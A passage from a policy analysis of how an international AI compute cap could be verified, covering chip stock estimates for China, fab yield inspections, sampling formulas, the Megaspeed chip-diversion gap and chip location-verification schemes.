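ChinaTalk does not subtract burnt-out chips, but this probably has only a modest effect on its 2025 total, because most of the chips were new. The oldest group, the A100s bought before the first export controls, is worth only 62,000 H100e. If all of them had failed, the stock inside China would be 3% smaller.

Judging by purchase dates, the average H100e in the count was probably a little over a year old. There is no reliable public data on how often these chips fail permanently, so an estimator can only try several rates. At 2% a year, about 44,000 of the 1.8 million H100e would have failed by the end of 2025, compared with about 110,000 at 5% and 215,000 at 10%. Even the highest of these figures is much smaller than the uncertainty about smuggling. Smuggled chips may fail permanently more often, since Nvidia won't service them and it is unclear how well other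 engineers can repair them.

Companies also retire chips that still work, to free space and electricity for better ones. The most detailed public evidence concerns CoreWeave, a large American cloud company, and even that is mostly assumption. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet in 2023. Those 17,000 processors included graphics cards and other low-power chips, and CoreWeave was replacing them with H100s. For 2026, Epoch AI assumes no retirements, because customers still want older models. Companies therefore seem to keep chips for as long as they are worth the electricity they use. Under a cap, a party could not easily buy better chips, so it would have good reason to keep its old ones running longer than companies do now.

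This makes early write-offs suspicious, and they could add up to a large hidden stock. Suppose a party declares a stock of 1.8 million H100e, 2% of it really fails each year, and the agreement lets the party replace whatever it loses. If the party reports losing 10% a year, it can take 144,000 working H100e off the register in the first year and replace them. After five years the declared stock is still 1.8 million, but the hidden stock is almost 700,000, even after allowing for failures among the hidden chips.

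Scher and colleagues' rule that a chip counts until inspectors certify its destruction would prevent this if inspectors also matched each destroyed chip to an entry in the register. Otherwise the party could hand over old or defective dies in new packages and keep the real chips. Inspectors should also compare failure rates for the same model in different countries. A party whose H100s fail five times as often as other parties' may have poor cooling, but it should still have to show inspectors the broken chips.

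### How much of the world's stock can be traced

Every party needs a starting count of its chips, so the problem extends well beyond China. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* shows that these figures are in H100 equivalents (H100e), so the number of physical chips is different.

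| Group | H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies named in the data | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese customers as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| All other owners | 3.36 million | 17% |

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 3.36 million H100e in the last row belong to smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and others. Most of these owners are probably not hiding anything, but nobody has a complete list of them. If all their chips were B200s, verifiers would have to find about 1.3 million.

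Even for the named companies, Epoch AI has not traced individual chips to buyers, as a treaty register would. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that revenue between them using analysts' estimates and the companies' total spending. The figures also leave out Nvidia's unsold inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Under a territorial cap, the chips in that inventory would count towards the opening stock of whichever country they were in.

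The estimates can be quite accurate for a company that publishes enough. CoreWeave reported having 250,000 processors at the end of 2024, and it reported its electrical capacity for 2025. Epoch AI estimates from these figures that CoreWeave was running about 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A second estimate, based on the computing power per megawatt at a large data centre in Texas, gives 734,000. Renting out the chips in Epoch AI's model would have brought in about $4.9 billion during the year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

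The same data are much less complete for China. The figure of 1.12 million H100e is a single total for all Chinese customers. It leaves out smuggled chips, and it leaves out chips from every Chinese designer except Huawei because Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers only the largest designers. These omissions explain nearly all of the difference from ChinaTalk's 1.8 million.

Inspectors may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's researchers have used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate large data centres, but the sites they have identified hold only about 15% of the 20.2 million H100e. They looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. In China they have located a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100e (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*), which is less than 5% of the 1.8 million. Federal Reserve staff (2026),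 who also use Epoch AI's data, treat the figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

The Huawei site also shows why electricity use is a poor guide to computing power unless the chip model is known. Its computing equipment can draw 170 megawatts. If it had the same computing power per megawatt as the Texas data centre, which uses Nvidia's Blackwells, it would have about 147,000 H100e. That estimate would be 80% too high, because Huawei's chips do less computation with the same electricity.

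## Inspecting fabs and packaging lines to confirm output

Outsiders disagree about whether 20% or 40% of SMIC's AI dies work. Inspectors on the test floor could find out quickly, because a fab tests every die and keeps the results. With access to the plant, they could replace most of the estimates in the output calculation with counts. But the counts come from the producer's own machines and records, so inspectors need checks at several points that would be hard to falsify together.

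### Following the wafers

A fab usually moves wafers in sealed carriers of 25, called lots, and each wafer has its own number on its surface. A line that starts 20,000 wafers a month starts 800 lots. If processing takes three months, about 60,000 wafers are in the line at any moment, so inspectors would learn little by comparing one month's starts with the same month's output. They should follow each lot to the end instead. Dies come in whole numbers, unlike nuclear material, which inspectors have to weigh and sample, so the accounts for a lot should balance exactly:

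dies on wafers started = dies sent to packaging + rejected dies + dies on scrapped wafers + dies in storage or still in the line

A 25-wafer lot for Huawei's Ascend 910C, with 80 dies per wafer, contains 2,000 dies to account for. The table lists the checks in the order a wafer reaches them.

| Point in production | What inspectors record | What the check catches |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of blank wafers | Deliveries, stock and wafers started | Wafers that the fab starts without reporting |
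| Lithography | Exposures by each machine and the product on each wafer | Unreported wafers, and AI dies declared as phone dies |
| Scrapping of damaged wafers | Number and condition of the wafers | Good wafers recorded as broken |
| Wafer test | Result and position of every die | Declared yields that differ from the test results |
| Cutting and sorting | Good dies removed and rejects left behind | Good dies recorded as scrap |
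| Transfer to packaging | Sealed containers leaving one plant and reaching the other | Dies that disappear on the way |
| Memory deliveries | Stacks received, used and left over | Unreported packages |
| Packaging and final test | Packages started, finished and failed, and the working cores in each | Working accelerators recorded as failures or as slower models |

Counting blank wafers is a weak first check, because a company with several fabs can bring some in from another site. Exposure counts help to catch these extra wafers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests putting instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supplies, checking what the fab buys, and monitoring everything that leaves the site. At ASML's figure of 34 exposures per wafer, a fab processing 20,000 wafers a month needs 680,000 exposures, and an extra 500 wafers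 would add 17,000. Fabs also repeat exposures after mistakes, so this check is better at finding hundreds of hidden wafers than a few dozen.

Inspectors need to know what is on the wafers as much as how many there are, since the same line can make AI chips or phone processors. These are easy to tell apart, because a wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's dies or 449 of Huawei's latest phone processor. Two AI chips of similar size are harder to distinguish. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors could infer a chip's performance from its design or from an independent teardown of the finished product. They could also compare the circuits on a few wafers with the declared design. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes examining a sample of chips partway through production.

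### Recording good dies as scrap

A producer that reports every wafer can still hide chips by declaring a yield slightly below the true one and keeping the difference. In the 910C example, 20,000 wafer starts a month and 80 gross dies per wafer give 19.2 million dies a year. Understating yield by one percentage point would hide 192,000 of them, or 96,000 pairs. At a 70% packaging yield, these would make about 67,000 accelerators, or roughly 52,000 H100e.

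If the fab's true yield is 39% and it declares 38%, the number of dies the packaging plant receives still matches the records. The declared yield is not suspicious either, because real yields can easily change by more than a percentage point in a year. On this line, the difference between the published yield estimates of 20% and 40% is about 1 million H100e a year.

False losses at other stages work the same way. The next table uses the same example and shows what a producer gains each year by understating each yield by one percentage point.

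| Yield understated by one point | Hidden each year | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Line yield (wafers that survive processing) | 2,400 wafers, with about 76,000 good dies | 20,000 |
| Die yield | 192,000 good dies | 52,000 |
| Packaging yield | 38,000 finished accelerators | 29,000 |

Together these small lies would hide about 100,000 H100e a year, or 5% of the line's output. A memory maker that processes 30,000 wafers a month, with 530 dies per wafer, could likewise hide 1.9 million dies a year by understating its yield by one percentage point. That is enough for about 240,000 eight-die stacks, or 60,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, before packaging losses.

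Comparing yields across products from the same line is too imprecise to expose a lie of this size. If inspectors know that 82% of 140 mm² phone dies work, the 910C's die should yield 39% under the Poisson model or 49% under the Seeds model. That ten-point difference equals about half a million H100e a year, so inspectors have to examine the rejected dies.

When a fab cuts up a wafer, sticky film holds the dies in place. A machine then lifts off the good dies and leaves the rejects. A photograph of the film should match the wafer map. If the map shows 31 good dies and the film has 35 gaps, four dies are missing. A line of this size produces about 660 films a day, which an automatic camera could photograph. The films should stay sealed or in view afterwards so nobody can take more dies from them.

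A producer could instead leave good dies among the rejects and recover them later. Inspectors would find these by retesting a random sample. Baker gives a formula for the sample size, which for a single round of testing is:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M ÷ N)

Here p is the chance of finding at least one false reject, M is the number of false rejects, and N is the total number of rejects. If the fab understates its yield by one percentage point, about 192,000 of its 11.8 million rejects are good. A sample of 183 rejects has a 95% chance of including at least one good die.

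In practice inspectors would need to retest more dies, because honest testing also rejects some good ones, for example when a test probe makes poor contact. Suppose 1% of honestly rejected dies pass a second test. Inspectors would then have to distinguish a pass rate of 1% from one of about 2.6%, which takes roughly 700 dies if they accept a 5% risk of error in either direction. Even repeated every quarter, this is little work compared with what the fab does every day.

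The harder problem is that the fab owns the test machine and wrote the test program, so it could set both to fail good dies during a retest. Inspectors could secretly mix in dies that passed the first time and see whether they pass again. They should also keep a sealed copy of the program and require the fab to explain every change to it.

A retest won't catch usable dies that the fab rejects under a strict standard. In the earlier salvage example, 39% of the 910C's dies are perfect, but 62% are usable if the producer accepts one bad core. A fab that accepts only perfect dies would truthfully record 4.4 million dies a year as rejects because they have one bad core. Those dies would fail again under the fab's own rules, but they could be made into accelerators totaling about 1.1 million H100e, more than 20 times what the producer gains by lying about one point of yield.

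Inspectors should therefore count all rejects and supervise their destruction, whatever the reason for rejecting them. The quantity is manageable, since a year's rejects from this line weigh about 14 tonnes at a wafer's full thickness, and silicon is easy to crush. Baker proposes that inspectors attend the destruction of chips and leave cameras running between visits. The fab's engineers would need to keep some rejects to study why the dies failed, so inspectors could allow them a small quota and have each die returned for destruction afterwards.

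Baker also suggests storing old chips until they are useless or obsolete, instead of verifying that they were destroyed. This would work badly for rejected dies under a compute cap. The cap is meant to slow the growth of computing power, so a five-year-old die might still be worth packaging, and the stored dies would be a reserve for a party planning to leave the agreement.

Under the rule by Scher and colleagues, defective chips count until their certified destruction. This almost covers the problem, but the rule refers to chips, and a party could argue that a die that was never packaged is not a chip. The text should also name dies, wafers and memory stacks.

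### Custody between plants

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a chain of custody in which firms document each transfer and storage of components along the chip supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, which would give each company a reason to check what it received before signing for it. Random audits from fabs to data centres would test the records.

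*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that tracing every chip on the market is not feasible, because sales pass through distributors and resellers in several countries. It instead proposes following a random sample through contracts, shipping manifests, transport logs and the receiving site's records. Tracing is much simpler between the fab and the packaging plant. There may be only two or three transfers, and the example line would send out about 800 lots a month, so inspectors could check every lot.

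Seals and counts matter more here than inspections at the exit. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF), which let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile as it left a former missile plant. Dies are much easier to smuggle than missiles. The 192,000 dies from one percentage point of yield weigh about 230 kilograms and take up roughly 100 litres without packing. A rucksack could carry 1,000 good dies, enough for accelerators totalling about 270 H100e, which is 17 times the draft agreement's threshold for a monitored cluster.

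A custody record also has to name the real holder. TSMC's records presumably showed that Sophgo bought the wafers that ended up with Huawei, which would have been accurate but incomplete. Inspectors should check that the dies reached the declared packaging plant instead of relying on the buyer's name.

### What the proposals specify

Article VI of the draft agreement covers production from memory and logic onwards. It leaves the monitoring methods, and even the definition of a production facility, to an annex that has yet to be written. If a monitored plant closed or was converted, monitoring would continue until the technical body had overseen the change. The Executive Council would have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment by consensus, even between members, because a fab can produce chips for many years after its owner leaves the agreement.

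Scher and Thiergart rate inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as highly feasible, and think it could be in place in less than a year. Inspectors would check the fab's claimed capacity, audit its inventory, install cameras and interview employees. Interviews could be especially useful for detecting falsely reported yields, since test engineers would know if someone had tightened the pass limits for no good reason. Scher and Thiergart give tracking raw materials and machine parts a medium feasibility rating, and think it would take one to three years to put in place.

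A "high" rating means only that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological obstacle. They assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. The rating seems fair for counting wafers and packages but is probably optimistic for retesting rejects, which requires access to the producer's test programs.

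To detect underreported output at a declared fab, Baker's appendix recommends the instruments and gate checks described above. To find undeclared machines inside such a fab, it adds searches and comparisons of the building with its declared layout, which could reveal a hidden room. Baker presents this as a demonstration that inspectors could adapt methods from nuclear arms control, not as a policy recommendation. The appendix's cost estimate assumes that inspectors can measure output without stopping production, and Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

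Wasil and colleagues propose estimating a fab's maximum output from simple measures, such as its floor area and number of lithography machines. This maximum can be well above actual output, as at the SMIC plant that had enough lithography machines for twice its actual production. The estimate can expose a declaration that is impossibly high, but a party under a cap would want to declare too little.

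Koopmanschap and Barten find fab inspections in only three of the eight proposals they compare, although six would track chip production in some way. They do not count Scher and colleagues' draft among the three, presumably because its annex is still blank.

If inspectors cannot track a plant's output, Article VI would halt its production of AI chips until they can. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the guarantee behind the whole system, since only a handful of companies make advanced chips and their key inputs. However, confirming that a line has stopped making AI chips while it still makes phone processors requires almost as much access as counting the AI chips, because someone still has to look at the wafers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete ban on new AI chips would rely on some monitoring of fabs. Outsiders could more easily confirm that an entire fab had shut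 down, but a shutdown would also end its production of phone processors, and a government that refused inspectors might well refuse to accept that.

### Where a fab ends

US rules treated two SMIC buildings as separate fabs, although an overhead track carried wafers between them and they operated as one fab (Patel et al., 2024). One building was on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to it. The other could import most advanced tools because it claimed to make only older kinds of chip.

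An inspector who counted wafers only in the restricted building could miss those that crossed the track and left through the other building. If 1,000 of the restricted building's 20,000 monthly wafers left this way, they would yield about 380,000 good dies a year, or 100,000 H100e. The facility's boundary should therefore enclose every place a wafer can reach without passing an inspector. At this site, that means both buildings, the track and any test area or storeroom connected to them. If the producer wants to keep one building outside the boundary, it can remove the track.

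Process names like "7 nm" are a poor basis for deciding which fabs an agreement covers. Patel and colleagues report that the memory maker CXMT escaped a US restriction without changing its process. The 2023 rules calculated the size of its circuits differently, which put the process just outside the restricted range, and the company also renamed it from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. If an agreement covered fabs "at 7 nm and below", companies could rename their processes in the same way. Inspectors could instead measure transistor density on a sample wafer and record which machines are in the building.

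Inspectors need to track machines at more sites than wafers because machines can be moved. A company can deliver a machine to a warehouse and later install it in any fab, restricted or not. Patel and colleagues conclude that export controls should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable. For a compute cap, this suggests keeping a national register of critical machines but counting output lot by lot only at sites that can make AI chips or their memory. Inspectors would visit ordinary fabs occasionally to check their machines, but would not have to count every car chip made there.

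### Yield as a trade secret

Chipmakers guard their yields. A customer who knows the yield can work out what a die costs and bargain for a lower price, and a rival can judge how far behind it is. Wafer maps are even more sensitive, because the pattern of failures can show which step of the process is going wrong. With the same information about a Chinese fab, the United States would know which of its export controls hurt most.

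Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a general trade-off between transparency and security, and note that inspectors may see more than they need to. They are optimistic about data centres, where a visitor would mostly see the building, the machines and the cables. A fab is probably more sensitive, since the choice and arrangement of its machines are valuable information. But missile plants were at least as sensitive, and the INF Treaty negotiators found inspection rules that both sides could accept.

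When a country declares its output, it reveals some information about yield. Anyone who knows that a line started 240,000 wafers and produced 2.65 million two-die accelerators can calculate that 28% of the gross dies ended up in working products. That figure combines die yield and packaging yield, so a rival could not work out either one exactly. The wafer maps and the process itself also remain secret.

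One way to protect a fab's secrets is to count only at packaging. Inspectors would record the dies and memory that enter the packaging plant and the accelerators that leave it, without entering the fab. If they covered every packaging line, they would have a good count of finished accelerators, but they would learn nothing about dies that never arrived. If they knew only that the fab's yield was between 20% and 40%, a party could hoard up to 3.8 million good dies a year without being detected, enough for about 1 million H100e once it had the memory. Counting at packaging is a sensible first stage for an agreement, but it would not prevent a party from preparing to leave.

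Under managed access, inspectors enter the fab, but the operator can cover equipment, switch off screens and choose the route, as long as it answers the inspectors' questions in some other way. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar limit for inspections of AI developers, in which inspectors would learn whether a forbidden training run was taking place but not what the permitted work was. At a fab, inspectors could stay out of the processing area almost entirely. They would need to see wafers enter, good dies leave and everything else go into the crusher. They could calculate the die yield from this but would not need the process settings or most of the wafer maps.

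The parties could also keep the yield secret from the inspectors. A sealed computer that both sides had examined could compare the camera counts with the fab's records and report only the lots that did not match. Harack and colleagues think similar privacy-preserving checks on AI computations would be workable after a few years of development, and a fab's die counts are much simpler data. The inspectors would still have to trust the cameras, and they would need at least brief access to the test program to retest rejects.

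The producer's objection is a good reason to limit who sees the yield data and in how much detail. Inspections should still include yield, because exempting it would leave the easiest way to hide dies unchecked.

### How large an undeclared fab could be

Inspecting declared fabs does not detect undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab able to make leading AI chips would be too large and complex to hide today, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. Scher and Thiergart also think secretly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult. Hundreds to thousands of specialists have the skills for advanced AI and chip work, and any of them could report the project.

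How plausible a secret line is depends heavily on its size. The table uses the 910C's die and assumes a 70% packaging yield. The last column assumes a die yield of 10%, which may be more realistic for a small secret line with little practice.

| Undeclared wafers per month | H100e a year at 39% die yield | H100e a year at 10% die yield |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,600 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 26,000 |
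| 5,000 | 510,000 | 130,000 |
| 20,000 | 2.0 million | 520,000 |

A hidden fab producing 20,000 wafers a month is very unlikely. It would need a huge clean building, constant deliveries and dozens of machines that only a few companies make. Baker proposes searching for such a fab by satellite and by monitoring what its suppliers sell, then inspecting suspicious sites at short notice.

A line making 1,000 wafers a month would be much easier to hide. If a lithography machine can make 100,000 exposures a month, the line would use about a third of one machine's time. It would still need at least one of every other type of tool, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. But a research line or a corner of an older fab might already have most of these tools. Neither Pengjin's site near a restricted chipmaker nor the reported transfer of other companies'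 tools to SMIC required a secret building.

The most plausible undeclared fab is therefore a small advanced line inside a known plant. Inspectors would be more likely to find it with a national register of machines and occasional visits to ordinary fabs than by searching for unknown buildings. Memory records would also help. A line with 1,000 wafers a month and a 39% yield would need about 1.5 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory a year to package its dies as 910Cs, which would be hard to hide from inspectors counting stacks at the memory makers. The operator could avoid that check by using the cheaper memory that Huawei uses in the Ascend 950PR.

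## Checking declared chips and looking for undeclared ones

Inspectors also have to check chips after they leave the factory, because an accelerator may run for years in a building far from the plant that packaged it. A few hundred random checks can give good evidence of whether the register is correct. Finding unregistered chips is much harder, and no known method does it reliably for small sites.

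### Registers, seals and cameras

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. A useful entry would list one chip's model, serial number, site and rack. If the registry gave only a total for each site, a party could show inspectors the same 5,000 chips at two sites in different weeks. With serial numbers, inspectors would notice that they had seen the same chips twice.

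Inspectors also need to know that each chip is the model on its label. They could measure its speed with a short test program. An owner can slow a chip down for the test but can't make it run faster than its hardware allows, so the chip's top speed is at least the measured speed. Opening a few chip packages would help catch fast chips that the owner had slowed down.

Seals save inspectors from counting everything again at each visit. A seal is a numbered tag or loop that nobody can open and close without leaving a trace. Nvidia's largest racks hold 72 accelerators each, so a million accelerators would fill about 13,900 racks, and inspectors could check the seals on those racks much faster than they could count the chips. But running chips fail. If 5% fail each year, technicians will have to open a 72-chip rack three or four times a year to replace them, and inspectors would need camera recordings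 of each repair. Seals work better for chips that are in storage or switched off. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have operators switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and seals could help to show that they stay off.

### How many chips to check

Baker's formula for retesting rejected dies works for any stock:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

The number of randomly chosen chips to check is n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f), where f is the share of chips with a fault and p is the chance of finding at least one of them. A fault could be a missing chip or a chip that is faster than the model on the register. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of the stock, inspectors need to check ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1 chips, which rounds up to 299.

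| Share of chips with a fault | Faulty chips in a stock of 1.8 million | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 18,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,800 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 180 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the stock, so 299 checks are enough for 50,000 chips or 5 million. But 1% of 5 million is 50,000 chips, which is a lot of computing power to miss. If 0.1% of the chips have a fault, a sample of 299 has a 26% chance of including one. Drawing a new sample every quarter raises the chance to 70% over a year.

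Sampling therefore works well for a cap on a country's total but poorly for a rule about small clusters. If 16 H100s (the draft agreement's threshold) disappeared from a stock of 1.8 million, inspectors would have to check more than 300,000 chips, over a sixth of the stock, for a 95% chance of noticing.

A small sample can still require a lot of travel. If a party keeps its chips at 200 sites of equal size, a random sample of 299 chips will be spread over about 155 of them. Inspectors could save time by visiting ten sites and counting everything there, but they would probably miss a fault confined to one or two sites. Inspectors should draw the sample themselves, after the party has submitted its register. The party should stop moving chips between sites until the checks are over, so that it can't fill a gap at one site with chips from another.

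### Sampling from someone else's list

These checks test only whether the register's entries are correct. Inspectors draw the sample from the register, so it can't include a chip that the party left off. In the earlier example of a party that holds 1.8 million H100e and declares 1.5 million, inspectors could check every declared chip and find nothing wrong.

To find unrecorded inventory, auditors pick goods from a company's shelves and look for them in the books. Inspectors could expose undeclared chips at declared sites the same way. To learn about chips held elsewhere, they need a list that the declaring party did not write, such as the chipmakers' shipping records.

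If every chip in the example counts as one H100e and the shipping records are complete, a sixth of the serial numbers in those records are missing from the register. A random sample of 17 serial numbers from the records would have a 95% chance of including at least one that is missing from the register. Getting a complete list is harder than sampling it. A maker's records show where it first sent a chip, which may not be where the chip is now. For chips that a country makes itself, the records also come from the party under inspection.

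### The Megaspeed gap

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. It imported at least 136,000 of them, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by Bloomberg and summarised by Thairath Online. Nvidia gave US officials its own count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. Bloomberg found this count 50,000 short, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Subtracting that shortfall from the customs figure puts Nvidia's count at about 86,000.

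Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres also held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported.

The gap proves that someone's records were wrong or incomplete, but not that 50,000 chips went to China. Some of the chips could have been in storage. US officials who visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024 reportedly found servers in sealed shipping crates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. The article treats the crates as a possible sign of diversion, but a company waiting for electricity or floor space would also have crated servers. The customs total may also include some chips twice, since a chip that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import data.

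Nvidia's assurances don't account for the missing chips either. In November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything in place. A month later it said it had found the missing hardware after checking more warehouses, but it did not say how many chips were there. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia had told US officials that it visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

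Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November. This is about 13% of the 136,000, so replacements for broken chips are unlikely to explain the imports. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

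A list of serial numbers would have helped to answer the question quickly. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips were gone, a random sample of seven serial numbers would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. A sample of about 400 would let inspectors estimate the number missing to within roughly 6,500. They would also need to know the chip models to work out how much computing power was missing. More than half of Megaspeed's imports were Blackwells, and 50,000 B200s have about as much computing power as 125,000 H100s.

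### Reports from the chip itself

A chip can also help prove its identity and location. The maker stores a secret number, called a private key, in each chip. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random message, and the chip uses the key to produce a signature that anyone can check with a matching public key. A printed serial number is easy to copy, but producing the right signature requires the private key.

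The same exchange can limit where the chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and each message has to go there and back:

greatest possible distance in km = 100 × round-trip delay in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km. A reply from southern China, about 2,000 km away, would take at least 20 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. For this reason, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers signal delay much harder to falsify than GPS, though much less precise. It also finds that software alone could probably verify location this way fairly cheaply.

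A signed report adds information about what the chip is doing. The chip's built-in software records details such as the software version or how busy the chip has been, and signs the record with the private key. Changing the report afterwards invalidates the signature.

| Check | What a correct result proves | What inspectors have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | A device with this chip's key answered | Nobody has copied the key, and the maker put it in only one chip |
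| Signal delay | That device is within a certain distance of the server | The key is safe, and the server is honest and where it should be |
| Signed report | The chip signed this report and nobody has altered it since | The key is safe, and the chip's software records the truth |

None of these checks works on a chip that is switched off or disconnected. A missing reply could mean that the chip is broken, in storage or in the wrong country, so someone has to go and look. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends checking location by signal delay and following up leads with physical inspections. It rates delay checks above video inspections and inventory software, but warns that all location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

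The imprecision of location checks is a serious problem for a compute cap. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually enough to identify the country, as export controls require, although most of Hong Kong is within 32 km of Shenzhen. Under a cap, inspectors may have to distinguish a declared building from another in the same city. Location checks could show that a chip had left the region, but inspectors would still need seals or visits to confirm that it was in the right building.

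### Nvidia's location software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, it said that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the tool. Fleet Intelligence will verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia has not given a start date.

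EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and signal delay and covers more than 100,000 processors. By Huang's figures, Nvidia had shipped the equivalent of 7 million Hopper and Blackwell accelerators outside China by October 2025, so 100,000 is under 2% of that total.

Nvidia also controls the tool. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands several times. Both recommendations seem sensible given Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's purchases, since a seller that relies on its partners' reports can lose track of tens of thousands of chips.

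The US Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. As introduced in May 2025, the bill required high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. These could include regular location checks, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. By November 2026 the draft allowed companies to use facility inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. These options differ a lot in strength. An attestation is a company's own statement of where its chips are, so an agreement that accepted attestations alone would add little to the original declaration.

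The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation. But Nvidia has since announced its own location requirement, so it evidently considers some form of tracking practical.

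The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. Bloomberg reported that the bill included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

Even if the act passes, it will cover only part of what an agreement would need. It applies to chips that leave the United States, but five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and keep much of it in the country. China would be unlikely to accept a cap under which only exported chips report their location.

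### Older chips and a rival's chips

Built-in checks are least useful for the chips US inspectors would most want to find. Koopmanschap and Barten note that older chips lack built-in security, and new software can't add a private key the maker never put in the hardware. Even if a chip has suitable hardware, the owner has to install the software and keep the chip connected.

ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100e of computing power inside China. About half comes from chips designed by Chinese companies, which Nvidia's software can't cover. About a quarter comes from smuggled chips, whose owners have strong reason not to report them. Only the remaining quarter comes from legally imported chips, and some of those are old.

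Huawei could build similar features into its own accelerators, but then inspectors would have to trust Huawei. A maker that creates the private keys could keep copies, and a chip with a hidden flaw could sign false reports. China would have the same doubts about Nvidia, and might also worry that the tracking software could switch chips off.

The two sides might find it easier to trust devices they had inspected together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes two kinds that inspectors could attach to existing chips. Network taps copy the data chips send each other, and sensors measure properties such as power use. Inspectors then check whether this information matches the work the operator declared. The chips don't need any security features, so the method could cover an old A100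 or an Ascend 910C. But the strongest network taps need redesigned hardware around the chip, and many of the technologies in the paper don't exist yet. The devices would also monitor only chips that inspectors already know about.

### How large a site has to be to stand out

Inspectors can search for undeclared chips that are running by looking for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten, in their July 2026 analysis, find that satellites can spot most large sites by their cooling equipment, but that smaller sites are much harder to spot. The table gives their assessment for sites that nobody has tried to hide. The data centre counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim.

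| Size of site (H100e) | Continuous power | Data centres worldwide above this power | How easily outsiders could recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | Mostly visible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Somewhere between the other two rows | Resembles many ordinary commercial buildings |
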